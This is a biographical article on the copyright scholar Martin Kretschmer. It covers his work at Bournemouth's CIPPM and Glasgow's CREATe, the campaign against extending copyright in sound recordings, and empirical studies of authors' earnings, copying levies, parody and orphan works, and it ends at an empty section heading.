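# Martin Kretschmer: copyright scholar and founding director of CREATe at Glasgow

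## From philosophy and journalism to Bournemouth, up to 2012

Martin Kretschmer is a legal scholar at the University of Glasgow, where he holds a professorship in intellectual property law. Since 2012 he has also led CREATe, a research centre there on copyright and the creative economy. He is best known for testing claims about copyright against data, such as what writers earn from it or who gains when legislatures extend it. AI has revived such questions. Companies train their models on copies of books, pictures and recordings, and lawmakers in Britain and the European Union are arguing over whether the companies need the copyright owners' permission. Kretschmer has taken part in both debates, as first-named author of CREATe's response to the UK government's consultation on copyright and AI and, in 2024/25, as chair of the European Copyright Society, a group of scholars that publishes joint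 opinions on law and policy.

Copyright gives the author of a work exclusive rights over it, above all the right to copy it, for the author's lifetime plus 70 years. Performers and record companies hold separate, shorter rights in sound recordings. Anyone else who wants to use the work needs a licence (the owner's permission, usually for a fee) unless an exception in the law permits that particular use without consent. Where licensing each use individually would cost too much, authors and performers use a collecting society, which licenses on behalf of many of them and shares out the money. In Britain, for instance, PPL collects from broadcasters and shops that play records. Most legal scholars study these rules by interpreting statutes and judgments, for example to work out when protection of a 1960 recording expires. Empirical legal researchers study what happens afterwards, such as whether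 the recording gets cheaper once anyone may reissue it, and whether anyone does reissue it.

### Philosophy, newspapers and the music business

Kretschmer studied philosophy before law. He was a student in Vienna and Berlin, and Internet Policy Review's short profile, *Prof Martin Kretschmer*, identifies the Berlin university as the Freie Universität. During the 1990s he worked as German consultant editor at BBC Worldwide, the broadcaster's commercial arm, and wrote for the German-language press and public radio and television. The Conversation's *Martin Kretschmer* lists *Die Zeit*, the *Frankfurter Rundschau* and the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* among the newspapers he wrote for. His doctorate, from University College London (UCL), is in philosophy, and the earliest publication listed on his University of Glasgow staff page, *Professor Martin Kretschmer*, is a 1993 review of two books on David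 Hume. Official biographies list his master's degree in law from the London School of Economics (LSE) before the doctorate, but he took the doctorate first. He explains this in the 25th-anniversary book of CIPPM, the Bournemouth centre he later helped to found, while correcting career summaries that four chatbots had written for him. He took the law degree after deciding to become an academic in intellectual property.

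From 1996 to 1999 he held a research fellowship at City University's business school in London. He was principal researcher on a £220,000 project about globalisation, technology and creativity in the music industry, supported by the Economic and Social Research Council, a public funder. One paper from those years, with George Klimis and Chong Ju Choi, dealt with "social contagion" in the cultural industries, where buyers follow other buyers, so that a small early lead can grow into a market where a few stars take nearly everything. Another, with Klimis and the composer and researcher Roger Wallis, looked at how music rights were moving between publishers, collecting societies and media conglomerates. Kretschmer has never assumed that a stronger right means more money for the typical musician, probably in part because he started with this research.

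### A centre with "policy and management" in its name

Kretschmer's job at Bournemouth came about through Ruth Soetendorp, a former youth and community worker who taught law there. While studying intellectual property among solicitors in 1989, she began to wonder who would teach the subject to the people who create it. The Patent Office paid for her to offer an hour's teaching to every discipline at the university, and half of the programmes accepted, including nursing. By her account in the CIPPM book, the Leverhulme Trust, a research charity, recognised this work in 1998 with an award for innovative teaching, which enabled the university to appoint Kretschmer. The University of Glasgow lists his post as full-time, funded by an £80,000 grant, and running from July 1999 to July 2001.

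Soetendorp and Kretschmer soon wanted a research centre, and took a train to Nokia's British research headquarters in Farnborough to discuss the idea with Tim Frain, a senior intellectual property lawyer at the company. Frain was enthusiastic. On the way home they decided to include both "policy" and "management" in the name, and settled on the Centre for Intellectual Property Policy and Management (CIPPM). It opened in 2000 with Kretschmer as director. Looking back in 2025, he conceded that the name was awkward, but said it stood for an attempt to study "what law does, rather than what it says". The early publications partly support this description. In 2001, for example, he and Soetendorp published a pilot study of how firms use business-method patents in out-of-court settlements, a practice about which statutes reveal little.

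In 2003 Bournemouth made him Professor of Information Jurisprudence, and he began researching artists' earnings with a small Arts Council grant. The centre's standing within the university, however, came from teaching income. He and Soetendorp, who took the lead, designed a postgraduate certificate for intellectual property professionals, taught over three residential weekends with online work in between. Kretschmer recalls that getting the professional bodies for patent and trade mark attorneys to accredit it was long and arduous. Within five years the course was taking 60 students a year, who also filled the room at CIPPM's public lectures.

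Soetendorp retired in 2007, and Kretschmer used the income from the courses to persuade the university to invest in new posts. He dates this turning point to around 2008, but the people he associates with it arrived over about five years. Ruth Towse, an economist who had studied the labour market for classical singers, knew him from the research programme that had funded his City University work. CIPPM hired her in 2007, and she started a one-day-a-week professorship the following year, when she retired from Erasmus University in Rotterdam. Paul Heald of the University of Georgia, who had compared the prices of bestselling books in and out of copyright, took another part-time chair. By April 2008 Kretschmer was listing both under CIPPM.

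The younger recruits, who came later, included Kris Erickson, who had trained as a political geographer and finished a doctorate on computer hackers in 2009. His article on responsibility for data breaches had interested Kretschmer, who was on the interview panel. Dinusha Mendis, who had qualified for the Bar before taking a doctorate in copyright law at Edinburgh, arrived in January 2011. She became co-director within the year and has directed the centre since 2022. Marcella Favale, an Italian lawyer, had written a report on copyright and contracts with Kretschmer in 2010 and dates her work at Bournemouth from 2012. This group produced CIPPM's studies for the UK government after the Hargreaves Review of 2011, which had recommended that copyright policy be based on evidence.

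### Five centuries of documents

Kretschmer also worked on a historical project alongside the surveys and teaching. In October 2005 the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), the public funder for those subjects, awarded him and Lionel Bently, a Cambridge law professor, £292,000 for a free digital archive called Primary Sources on Copyright (1450–1900). Five research fellows gathered material from Italy, France, Britain, Germany and the United States. The archive opened in March 2008 at Stationers' Hall in London, where publishers once had to register their books to obtain protection. Bently and Kretschmer, in *Primary Sources on Copyright (1450-1900)*, count 550 sources and 10,000 pages, with facsimiles, transcriptions, translations and commentary. The oldest document at the launch was a printing monopoly that Venice granted to the German craftsman Johannes of Speyer in 1469. The launch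 also featured the original parchment of the Statute of Anne of 1710, the first general copyright law, which gave authors and their publishers 14 years of protection.

*Primary Sources on Copyright revisited* (Bently, Bergel and colleagues, 2022) includes a talk in which Kretschmer explained how the editors chose documents. They looked for ones that allow alternative readings of copyright history, especially those that show where the story of steady progress took shape and where it breaks down. They also wanted evidence of how law and commerce affected each other, and of influence across borders. At the launch, Kretschmer made the political point that the sources reveal "many more ways to reconfigure copyright norms than surface in current debate". In its announcement, the University of Cambridge went further and described the publishers' appeal to the natural rights of authors as, more often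 than not, a smokescreen for market control. The archive can document cases of this but cannot establish how often it happened, because the editors did not set out to collect a representative sample.

In the 2021 talk, Kretschmer wondered whether the ambition to rewrite copyright history had been futile. Almost no French scholars used the archive, he said, and British and American ones mostly read the sources of their own law. But the companion volume, *Privilege and Property* (2010), had drawn more than 50,000 online readers, far more than an academic monograph usually reaches. The archive, Primary Sources on Copyright, added a Spanish section in 2012, a Dutch one in 2015, Jewish law in 2016 and the Vatican in 2021. It now holds over 700 documents from more than 20 jurisdictions.

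### The fight over sound recordings

The archive was launched during a dispute over how long copyright should last. In February 2008 Charlie McCreevy, the European commissioner for the internal market, announced that he would propose extending protection for sound recordings from 50 years to 95. Within days the *Financial Times* published a letter from Kretschmer. Colleagues who responded to the letter were invited to Bournemouth on 19 May to review the evidence and write to the European Commission.

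In his invitation to the meeting, *The Proposed Copyright Term Extension for Sound Recordings*, Kretschmer (2008) asked participants to establish what was known empirically. But he also wrote that everyone present agreed that the talk of ageing performers was "a cover for rent seeking by the Record Industry", and that the group needed a convincing reply to the industry's argument about trade. The group had therefore reached its conclusion before the review began. That does not make the evidence wrong, but it is a reason to examine each argument separately, and the arguments vary in strength.

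*Creativity stifled?* (2008), a joint statement drafted by Kretschmer and signed by some 50 scholars and practitioners, went to the Commission on 16 June. It began with McCreevy's claim that, for session musicians, airplay royalties were "often their sole pension". The signatories replied that artists' earnings depend mainly on their contracts, and that the top tenth take between 80 and 90 per cent of the total. From collecting societies' annual reports, they estimated that a typical performer received a few hundred pounds a year at most. They argued that a longer term would not raise that sum, because if broadcasters and shops went on paying the same fees, the money would be divided among more recordings and more heirs. There was a precedent in Sweden, where, after the term for composers grew by 20 years, the share of performing royalties that went to dead composers rose from 2.4 per cent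 in 1995 to 14.1 per cent in 2006. The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that fees would stay constant. PPL's income had grown from £80.9 million in 2003 to £115 million in 2007, though the signatories attributed the rise to users' willingness to pay and not to the length of copyright.

The case was much stronger on the supply of music. A right granted in 2008 cannot have encouraged anyone to make a record in 1958. Seventeen economists, including five Nobel laureates, had made the same point to the US Supreme Court in 2002. The industry's better argument was that an owner with exclusive rights would look after old recordings and keep them on sale. Against this, the statement could cite Tim Brooks's 2005 survey of historically important American recordings for the Library of Congress. Rights holders had kept only 14 per cent of those made before 1965 available, while 22 per cent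 had been reissued only by others.

The effect on prices was harder to establish. A study by PriceWaterhouseCoopers for the record industry had compared 129 albums from the 1950s and found no significant price difference between those in and out of copyright. The statement countered with Heald's work on 334 bestselling books, where the typical list price was $4.45 for titles out of copyright and $8.05 for the rest. The signatories admitted that comparable evidence for records was missing. They argued instead that it was "simply preposterous" to claim both that a longer term would not affect prices and that record companies needed it for their revenues. This goes too far, because a label that can stop rivals from reissuing an album keeps all of that album's sales, even if the price doesn't change.

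On trade, the statement pointed out that European owners already had the 95-year term inside the United States, and that four multinationals accounted for over 70 per cent of global record sales, so nobody could be sure where any extra revenue would end up. It also suggested that governments could better help musicians by regulating copyright contracts, or by giving living performers a right to equitable remuneration, a share of the income that they would keep even after signing away their copyright. In July, Kretschmer and sixteen colleagues, among them the directors of most of Europe's leading intellectual property institutes, made the case in a letter to *The Times*. Patry (2008) reprinted the letter on an American copyright blog in *The EU Railroads Term Extension*.

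The British government supported the 50-year term after the Gowers Review of 2006 but had changed its position by March 2009. Kretschmer and Towse joined other scholars in asking the minister for the evidence behind the change (Bournemouth University, *Academics challenge music copyright policy*, 2009). The following month, the European Parliament voted by 377 to 178 for a compromise of 70 years. In *Press Release Copyright Extension*, Kretschmer and Towse suggested that the directive could still benefit living performers if it ended the longer term at the artist's death, forbade its transfer to record companies, had collecting societies manage it, and regulated contracts during the existing term.

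The Council of Ministers adopted the 70-year term on 12 September 2011. Kretschmer called it "a dreadful day for musicians and consumers", according to Out-Law News' *Consumers will lose out following extension of performers' copyrights, academic claims*. He estimated that the extension would cost the public more than €1 billion, with 72 per cent of the benefit going to record labels and only 4 per cent to the musicians whom the ministers had cited as facing an income gap late in life. His figures did not address the ministers' second reason, that performers who outlive their rights also lose the power to stop objectionable uses of their recordings. The campaign had failed, although the proposed term had been cut from 95 years to 70. The professors probably deserve little credit for that cut, since several governments opposed any extension.

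### Leaving Bournemouth

In 2012 the University of Glasgow and the AHRC approached Kretschmer about directing a new national copyright centre, which became CREATe. He was by then well known in government, having spent half his time in 2010/11 at the UK Intellectual Property Office studying copyright levies. His last large event as head of CIPPM was a symposium with Towse that November called "What Constitutes Evidence for Copyright Policy?", which became CREATe's first publication.

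Before he left, Kretschmer invited academics who might succeed him to visit Bournemouth and meet the team. In the CIPPM book, he remembers the handover as almost seamless. According to Mendis, he left at the end of 2012, and Maurizio Borghi took office in May 2013. Like Kretschmer, Borghi had started in philosophy, and he then did a doctorate in economic history on the origins of modern authorship. He had first encountered CIPPM through the copyright history archive, and in 2008, as a law lecturer at Brunel University, he had signed the statement on sound recordings.

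## Measuring what copyright does, from 2003

Kretschmer began by measuring musicians' earnings. The Arts Council grant of 2003 paid for a review of British and German data in which he separated musicians' copyright income from their other income. Copyright income was small for nearly everyone. In *Authors' Earnings from Copyright and Non-Copyright Sources*, Kretschmer and Hardwick (2007) estimate that about 1,500 British composers and songwriters, or 5 per cent, earned at least the average national wage from copyright alone in 2000.

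In 2005 the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), which collects fees for British writers from users such as schools and broadcasters, commissioned a similar study of writers. Kretschmer persuaded Philip Hardwick, a Bournemouth econometrician who had worked mainly on finance, to join him. In the CIPPM book he credits Hardwick with bringing rigour to the discussions.

### What writers earn

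Under European copyright law, authors are supposed to receive an "appropriate reward" for the use of their work. Kretschmer and Hardwick wanted to know whether a typical writer does. In spring 2006 they sent 25,000 questionnaires, 19,500 to ALCS members and the rest to members of two German writers' associations. They received usable answers from 1,334 writers in Britain and 242 in Germany. They asked separately about income from writing, total personal income and household income. They also asked how respondents divided their time, so that they could identify "professional" authors, defined as those who spent more than half their time writing.

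The British professionals had a median writing income of £12,330, about 64 per cent of the median for all employees. The top tenth earned about 60 per cent of the group's income and the bottom half about 8 per cent. In Germany the median was €12,000 (£8,280), or 42 per cent of the national figure, and the top tenth earned 41 per cent of the income. German writers were further below the national figure than this, because that figure is after tax and theirs is before tax.

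The 525 British professionals who reported their writing income earned a mean of £28,340, compared with £23,400 for all employees. But 38 of them had made £100,000 or more, with an average of £188,062, so 7 per cent of the group received almost half of its income. The other 487 averaged about £15,900. One writer who made £800,000 raised the mean for the whole group by some £1,500. The size of the top incomes does not affect the median, which is the income of the writer in the middle of the ranking.

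Kretschmer and Hardwick wrote in their preface that copyright law had "empirically failed" to reward authors as intended. The survey supports this if the aim is a decent living for the typical professional. It doesn't show what the same writers would have earned under weaker or stronger copyright, since all of them worked under copyright. Comparing Britain and Germany helps only a little. Germany's narrower spread of incomes might be due to its closer regulation of copyright contracts, but Kretschmer and Hardwick also mention that British authors sell into a worldwide English-language market, where a bestseller earns far more.

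Collecting societies pay authors according to actual use, so their payments gave Kretschmer and Hardwick a more direct clue. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and 1 when one person earns everything. For British professionals it was 0.63 for income from writing and 0.78 for payments from the collecting society ALCS. The difference may come from publishers' advances, which authors receive before anyone knows how a book will sell. Kretschmer and Hardwick inferred that copyright may make a risky profession riskier. That is plausible, though readers' habits probably account for much of the inequality, and any system that pays by use would reproduce it.

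Researchers at Queen Mary University of London repeated the survey in 2014. Kretschmer, by then at Glasgow, led the next round, reported in *UK Authors' Earnings and Contracts 2018* (Kretschmer, Azqueta Gavaldon and colleagues, 2019). Amy Thomas, a Glasgow lecturer in intellectual property, led the 2022 round, reported in *UK Authors' Earnings and Contracts 2022* (Thomas, Battisti and Kretschmer, 2022). The medians below are for British writers who spend at least half of their working time writing.

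| Survey | Writers contacted | Writers who answered | Median income from writing | Same, in 2021 pounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 19,500 | 1,334 | £12,330 | £17,608 |
| 2014 | about 35,000 | 1,477 | £11,000 | £12,455 |
| 2018 | about 50,000 | 2,696 (5,521 started) | £10,497 | £11,329 |
| 2022 | about 60,000 | 2,759 (some only in part) | £7,000 | £7,000 |

After inflation, the median fell by 60 per cent between the first round and the last. The share of these writers who lived from writing alone fell from 40 per cent in 2006 to 28 per cent in 2018 and 19 per cent in 2022. The pandemic explains only part of the latest drop. Thomas and her colleagues asked about two tax years, and the median for 2019/20, which ended two weeks into the first lockdown, had already fallen to £8,000.

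The share of the top earners is harder to follow because the reports calculate it differently. In 2018 the top tenth of all writers took about 70 per cent of income from writing. The 2022 figure of 47 per cent covers everything that authors earn, including salaries from other jobs, so the drop does not show that income from writing became more equal. The Gini coefficients for writers who spend at least half their time on writing are easier to compare. They were 0.63 in 2006, 0.69 in 2014, 0.71 in 2018 and 0.70 in 2022. Inequality rose early on and then levelled off, while the median went on falling.

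Fewer than one in twenty of the writers contacted in 2022 replied, and the £7,000 median is based on 588 of those replies. A low response rate matters little if those who reply resemble those who don't. The researchers could check this because ALCS knows what it pays its members. In the first survey, British respondents reported a median ALCS payment of £200, while the true median was £81. In 2018 the figures were £170 and £143. Low earners had evidently replied less often, so the published medians for writers as a whole are probably too high. Kretschmer and Hardwick suspected that many star novelists had not replied either, which would make the mean and the top earners' share too low.

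The trend has a different weakness, because each round reached new respondents while ALCS grew greatly. Its payouts rose from about £13 million in 2004 to £30 million in 2017, which gave occasional writers more reason to join. Counting only people who spend half their working time writing should exclude most of them, but the researchers had to rely on respondents' own accounts of their time. A fall of 60 per cent is probably too large to result from changing membership, but the exact figure is less certain.

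ALCS also has an obvious interest in evidence that writers are badly paid. It agreed by contract to respect the independence of the first survey, and in 2022 a publicly funded research centre on the creative industries matched its funding, according to CREATe's *Authors' Earnings and Contracts*. Some of the findings were inconvenient for ALCS, such as the unequal distribution of its own payments. ALCS had more influence over who took part. In its 2022 notice, it told members "we want you to be paid fairly", which may have attracted dissatisfied members. Low incomes are also not in themselves a case for higher collecting-society fees. In 2018 the median ALCS payment reported by writers who spent at least half their time writing was £196 a year, so doubling the fees would have given the typical writer in this group less than £4 extra a week.

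Kretschmer, Bently and two colleagues also surveyed British designers, artists, illustrators and photographers in 2011. The University of Glasgow lists newer surveys, with Arthur Ehlinger as first author, of audiovisual performers and visual artists in 2024 and screen directors in 2025. Kretschmer has used earnings data to argue that creators should get a share of AI licence fees.

### Levies on copying devices

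During his fellowship at the Intellectual Property Office in 2010/11, Kretschmer studied private copying levies, which Britain had never introduced. These are charges on blank discs and copying equipment that collecting societies pass on to rights holders. Under British law at the time, people who copied their own CDs onto an MP3 player infringed copyright. European law had since 2001 allowed governments to permit private copying if rights holders received "fair compensation", and most countries raised the money through a levy. The Office wanted to know whether Britain could legalise private copying without one.

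In *Private Copying and Fair Compensation* (2011), Kretschmer found levies in 22 of the 27 EU member states, with very little consistency among them. All 22 applied them to blank media, 18 to MP3 players and four to personal computers. Revenue ranged from €0.02 per head in Romania to €2.60 in France. Total EU revenue rose from about €170 million in 2001 to €568 million in 2004, then fell to €415 million in 2009 as blank discs went out of use and manufacturers contested charges on newer products. Recording artists received less than one cent per album. He called the system "deeply irrational" because the harm done by copying could not vary enough between countries to explain such different charges.

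He also tested whether levies make devices more expensive by comparing the lowest online prices for the same products in up to 20 countries in April 2011. The levy on one Hewlett-Packard printer ranged from €0.72 to €56, yet the printer cost about the same in Germany, where the levy was high, as in Britain, where there was none. The correlation between the printer's price and the combined levy and value added tax was only 0.29, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For Apple's iPod Touch, the correlation was 0.84. Kretschmer concluded that competition forces printer makers to absorb the levy, while Apple can pass it on to customers.

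The printer result is more convincing than the iPod figure, which doesn't show what the levy alone did to the price. Shop prices include value added tax (VAT), so some correlation between price and total tax is built in. Scandinavian shoppers, who pay some of Europe's highest VAT rates, also seemed willing to pay more for gadgets in general.

The policy question depended on what counts as harm. In slides for a talk at the World Intellectual Property Organization, *Private Copying and Fair Compensation* (2012), Kretschmer distinguished two meanings. Lawyers think of harm as a lost licence fee, but this is circular, because once the law permits a copy, nobody needs a licence for it and there is no fee to lose. Economists think of harm as a lost sale. On this view a seller may lose nothing, because customers will pay more for an album they can also play in the car, and the seller can price it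 accordingly.

Ian Hargreaves, a former newspaper editor, took up this argument in the Hargreaves Review, his May 2011 report to the government. He asked for evidence in place of lobbying and recommended several exceptions, including for private copying and parody, and a way to license works whose owners nobody can find. He cited Kretschmer's research when proposing a narrow private copying exception without compensation, arguing that sellers had already included such copying in their prices. Kretschmer later stressed that his study and the review were "entirely separate processes". He agreed about the narrow exception, but he had also found a possible economic case for levy-like payments if the law allowed much more, such as downloading for personal use or sharing adaptations among friends.

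The government accepted the recommendation in August 2011, and the exception took effect in October 2014. Music industry bodies challenged it in the High Court, which held in 2015 that the government's evidence did not justify its conclusion that rights holders would suffer little or no harm. The court quashed the exception less than ten months after it took effect. Kretschmer's price comparisons could not have supplied the missing evidence, because they show who bears the cost of a levy, and the court needed to know how many sales private copying displaces.

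### Parodies on YouTube

After the review, the Intellectual Property Office invited researchers to study the likely effects of the other proposed exceptions. It offered £16,000 for a study of parody. Kris Erickson designed the study, his first since finishing his doctorate. He worked on it with Kretschmer and Dinusha Mendis, who supplied the expertise in copyright law. Kretschmer has complained that chatbots credit him with this research, which he says Erickson "very much" shaped.

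The team had to find out whether letting people parody songs without permission would hurt the owners of the originals. Erickson chose YouTube because much parody was appearing there in 2012 and because the site displayed view counts, which could also be used to estimate advertising revenue. CIPPM had no software developers, so doctoral students collected most of the data by hand. The sample was 8,299 user-made parodies of the top 100 singles in the British charts of 2011.

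If people watch a parody instead of the original, a song with many parodies should have a smaller audience than a comparable song with few. The researchers found no evidence of this. But successful songs attract both viewers and parodists, which could hide some damage, and a few hits draw most of the views, which makes any average unstable. In the CIPPM book, Erickson says that they could not fully deal with causality at first. Viewing figures also leave out the fee that an owner might have charged the parodist, though counting that lost fee as harm is circular, because a parody exception is designed to remove it.

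Erickson and Kretschmer returned to the same data in their 2018 paper on takedowns. Some of the videos had since been removed at the request of copyright owners, so the two could compare what owners did with what they said. Owners who defend their right to remove parodies usually argue that the videos cost them money. If so, they should target the videos most likely to do that. According to Erickson, the pattern of removals did not match the owners' economic arguments. This is a neat way to study companies' motives without asking them, although an owner may also remove a video because it is offensive, or without looking at it closely.

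Britain adopted an exception for parody, caricature and pastiche in 2014, and it is still in force. Erickson says that the research supported the change, and Bournemouth successfully used the research as a case study in the national assessment of university research. It is hard to judge how much the research influenced the change, because the Gowers Review had proposed the same exception in 2006, giving the idea official backing well before the researchers counted videos.

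### Works without a traceable owner

Archives hold many letters, photographs and recordings that are still in copyright but whose owners nobody can identify or locate. Lawyers call these orphan works. An archive that puts them online without permission breaks the law. Hargreaves wanted the government to solve this through licensing, which raised the question of how much it would cost to use the works legally.

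Marcella Favale, Kretschmer and Mendis simulated the process for the Intellectual Property Office. They sent requests to the national bodies that handle such permissions, as prospective users would, and analysed the replies for evidence of costs. The project also included pricing experiments and a comparison of different countries' laws. A simulation shows the terms an official body actually offers, which is better than asking archivists to guess, but it leaves out most of the work of looking for the owner before making a request.

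A later European project, EnDOW, led by Kretschmer's successor at Bournemouth, Maurizio Borghi, explored whether volunteers could help with the "diligent search" that the law requires before anyone treats a work as an orphan. Erickson's team at Glasgow borrowed the idea of a simulation from the earlier study. They hired a professional archivist and timed her with a stopwatch as she tried to trace the owners of a sample of works. The cost of her labour soon became impractical, above all for large collections. One archivist's times can't provide a reliable national average, but the hours add up with every item, so the problem hardly depends on her speed. Erickson thought that volunteers, though unpaid, were still "far from an ideal solution".

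The licensing scheme that Britain opened in October 2014 did not remove this cost, because applicants must carry out a diligent search before they pay the Intellectual Property Office for a licence to use the work. The Office holds the money in case the owner turns up.

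## CREATe at Glasgow: founding, funding and research since 2012

CREATe opened in October 2012 with Kretschmer as director and a grant of £4,164,478 from three public research councils, which fund the arts and humanities (AHRC), the social sciences, and engineering. The full cost was £5 million, as British universities normally pay part of the cost of council-funded research. The centre was originally called the Centre for Copyright and New Business Models in the Creative Economy. According to the University of Glasgow, the founding members were Glasgow, Edinburgh, St Andrews, Strathclyde, East Anglia, Nottingham and Goldsmiths in London. Eight more universities, including Bournemouth, received money for individual projects.

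By the end of 2017 the consortium had completed 60 projects. Lawyers worked alongside economists, computer scientists, psychologists and ethnographers on subjects from online business models to human rights. The Intellectual Property Office, the innovation foundation Nesta and companies in the creative industries had helped to design the programme. Their involvement gave CREATe an audience in government from the start, but it also let organisations with an interest in the findings influence what it studied.

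### What counts as evidence

Kretschmer and Towse held their symposium on evidence at Bournemouth on 8 November 2012, and CREATe published the proceedings the following January. They asked the speakers to discuss only what counts as evidence for changing copyright law, not what the law ought to be. The starting point was the Intellectual Property Office's request, in guidance issued after the Hargreaves Review, for evidence that was clear, verifiable and open to peer review. Civil servants, interest groups, social scientists and lawyers each had a panel.

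Towse opened by saying that economists want to know whether copyright causes people to create more, and that data can at best fail to refute the hypothesis that it does. A government had once asked her to calculate the value of copyright to its country, and she did not see how any economist could do it.

Kretschmer and Erickson then presented their YouTube parody study as a worked example. According to the transcript published by CREATe, Kretschmer warned that the link between many parodies and a large audience for the original was only a correlation. But he immediately described the finding that parodies do not replace the original as "robust", although a correlation cannot establish this. He was more careful about the legal question, and asked the audience if a study of economic harm could show whether the law should permit parody at all.

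Nick Munn, the Intellectual Property Office's deputy director for copyright, doubted that anyone could interpret evidence neutrally. In CREATe's *Policy-makers' view on evidence for evidence-based policy*, he explained that civil servants have to work within the outlook of the government of the day. A government that cares most about freedom will approach parody differently from one that cares most about protecting people. He wanted researchers to provide data that could predict the effects of a change. His colleague Pippa Hall, an economist, worried that strict standards would scare people off, and preferred weak evidence with stated limits to no evidence at all.

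Linda Humphries of the Cabinet Office had just run a consultation on open technical standards for government computing, after hearing mainly from large suppliers. She published comments online as they arrived, hoping the two sides would argue with each other. But supporters of open standards posted publicly while opponents sent emails, so the two sides debated only when she invited people to round tables.

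The interest groups complained about how officials handled evidence. In CREATe's *Stakeholders' view of evidence for copyright policy*, Peter Bradwell of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights, said that a film policy review by the culture department put the damage from infringement to film and television at about £500 million and attributed the figure to a research company that did not exist. Bradwell traced the number to a video trade association's unpublished study, where it seemed to cover all the copyright industries. Frances Lowe of PRS for Music, the composers' and publishers' collecting society, objected that the government had used evidence about collecting societies that the societies had not yet seen.

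Andrew Prodger, who ran the collecting society for film and television performers, pointed out that there are no British data on what performers lose without a right that has never existed in Britain. He offered what he called a story, not evidence, about two actors. Clive Dunn, who had died the day before, received payments for repeats of the television comedy *Dad's Army* all his life. Joan Sims earned nothing further from the *Carry On* films and died poor. The comparison shows what repeat payments can mean to one person, but not how many performers were in Sims's position.

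Joost Poort, an economist at the University of Amsterdam, gave an example of a true figure that misleads. His research had found that people who share music files illegally are the industry's best customers. The record industry answered similar American findings with a survey in which only 35 per cent of file sharers paid for downloads. Poort found the same percentage in his own data, reproduced in *What Constitutes Evidence for Copyright Policy?* (Kretschmer and Towse 2013), but among people who did not share files, only 8 per cent paid. He also challenged an anecdote popular with reformers, that the director of the film *Downfall* enjoyed the parodies of it that his film company had removed from YouTube. When Poort and his colleagues surveyed 5,000 creators, most opposed remixing.

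Lilian Edwards, then CREATe's deputy director, used France's warnings to suspected file sharers to show the limits of quantitative evidence. France had sent 1.15 million first warnings, about 103,000 second warnings and 340 third ones, but only interviews could establish whether people had stopped copying, subscribed to Spotify or learned to hide their connection. Estelle Derclaye of Nottingham wanted evidence on wellbeing as well as growth, because copyright also has non-economic aims. Sir Robin Jacob, a former appeal judge, replied that copyright was primarily about money.

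Kretschmer said that policy tends to reflect power structures, according to The IPKat's *Theorising before you have all the evidence* (2012). In CREATe's *What did we learn?*, he and Towse concluded that in government "policy-based evidence still appears as valid as evidence-based policy". They pointed out that ministers had backed the longer term for sound recordings, contrary to a review the government itself had commissioned. Two proposals came out of the event. A small panel of independent scientists could check the quality of what lobbyists submit, and the government could redesign its consultations to reach people outside organised groups and to define the burden of proof for changing the law.

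A panel would probably have caught the £500 million figure. Deciding who should carry the burden of proof is harder, because evidence on copyright is so scarce that whoever carries it will usually lose. A rule that anyone who wants a change must prove its benefits would have blocked the longer term for recordings. It might also have blocked the parody exception, for which Kretschmer's own team could offer only a correlation.

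### Two websites for different readers

CREATe has tried to make evidence easier to find through the Copyright Evidence portal, a catalogue of empirical studies for researchers and policymakers. Kretschmer chairs its editorial board. Each entry has fields for a study's data, methods of collection and analysis, industries and countries, so a civil servant can check, for instance, whether anyone has compared several countries. The entries help readers judge a study but do not grade it, so the portal does only part of what the proposed panel would have done. It also includes publications without data, such as the 2012 symposium, which is listed as having none.

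CopyrightUser.org explains British copyright law in plain language, partly through films, for people who have to deal with it but are not lawyers. Bartolomeo Meletti, who had worked in research and media production at CIPPM, has led its development since 2012. He worked with the copyright historian Ronan Deazley on *The Game is On!*, a six-part web series about Sherlock Holmes, and the first episode won them an AHRC award in 2015. A sister site, CopyrightUser.eu, covers European law. Meletti has also helped to write codes of practice on what documentary makers and film teachers may reuse without permission, according to the University of Glasgow's *Mr Bartolomeo Meletti*.

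### Money and names after 2017

When the founding grant ended, CREATe joined larger consortia. From October 2018 to March 2023 it belonged to the Creative Industries Policy and Evidence Centre, a £6 million project led by Nesta, of which Glasgow received £610,000. Kretschmer led the project's work on intellectual property and regulation. CREATe was also a partner in reCreating Europe, an EU-funded project on copyright and cultural diversity directed from Pisa. Glasgow received €454,000 of that project's €3.1 million. During these years the centre called itself the UK Copyright and Creative Economy Centre, but by 2024 it had become the Centre for Regulation of the Creative Economy.

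The AHRC now funds CREATe as national research infrastructure, with about £1 million for 2024 to 2028. That is roughly £250,000 a year, compared with almost £800,000 under the first grant, though that grant also funded work at 14 other universities. The new money supports the websites, contact with policymakers and training.

Smaller grants pay for much of the research, and some come from organisations with a position in the copyright debate. Collecting societies and the directors' association paid £45,000 for the recent earnings surveys. Knowledge Rights 21, a programme that campaigns for wider access to knowledge through libraries, gave €80,000 for a study of how libraries lend e-books. Microsoft contributed €30,000 to a project with Amsterdam on rethinking the economic rights in EU copyright law. CREATe does not depend on a single interest, because it has funders on both sides. Readers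 of any one study can still apply Poort's advice from the symposium, which was to look harder for spin but not to dismiss research because of who paid for it.

### A price for free photographs

Hargreaves had suggested that overly rigid copyright might hold back innovation. If so, public domain works, which anyone may use because copyright does not protect them, should have measurable economic value. The Economic and Social Research Council and the Intellectual Property Office together provided about £95,000 to test this. The value of such works is hard to measure because nobody pays for them, so they have no market price.

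In *The Valuation of Unprotected Works*, published in the *Harvard Journal of Law and Technology* in 2015, Paul Heald, Erickson and Kretschmer estimated the value of freely reusable images on Wikipedia. They studied its biographies of authors, composers and lyricists. Because Wikipedia relies mainly on images that anyone can reuse, people who lived long ago are more likely to have a picture on their page than people from the age of copyrighted photography. The researchers used the fees of commercial picture agencies to estimate what the volunteers who build the pages had saved by not buying licences. They also estimated how many extra visits a page receives when it has an image. Using a random sample of 300 further pages, they extrapolated to Wikipedia as a whole and estimated that the images were worth $246 million to $270 million a year.

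The narrow range makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Without free images, most of the pages would have none, because Wikipedia's volunteers would hardly have paid an agency for each picture. The fees are therefore not money that anyone saved. Kretschmer had criticised similar reasoning about lost licence fees in the debate on private copying. The estimate based on visits avoids this problem but has others. Famous people attract both readers and pictures, so it is difficult to separate the effect of pictures on visits completely from the effect of fame. Wikipedia also carries no advertising, so any cash value for an extra visit has to be based on what other websites earn.

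Neither method measures what a picture is worth to a reader, which could be more than the fee or much less. The study makes a good case that the public domain has substantial value that national accounts miss, but a government considering a longer copyright term should not use the $246 million figure in its calculations.

### Governments before the European court

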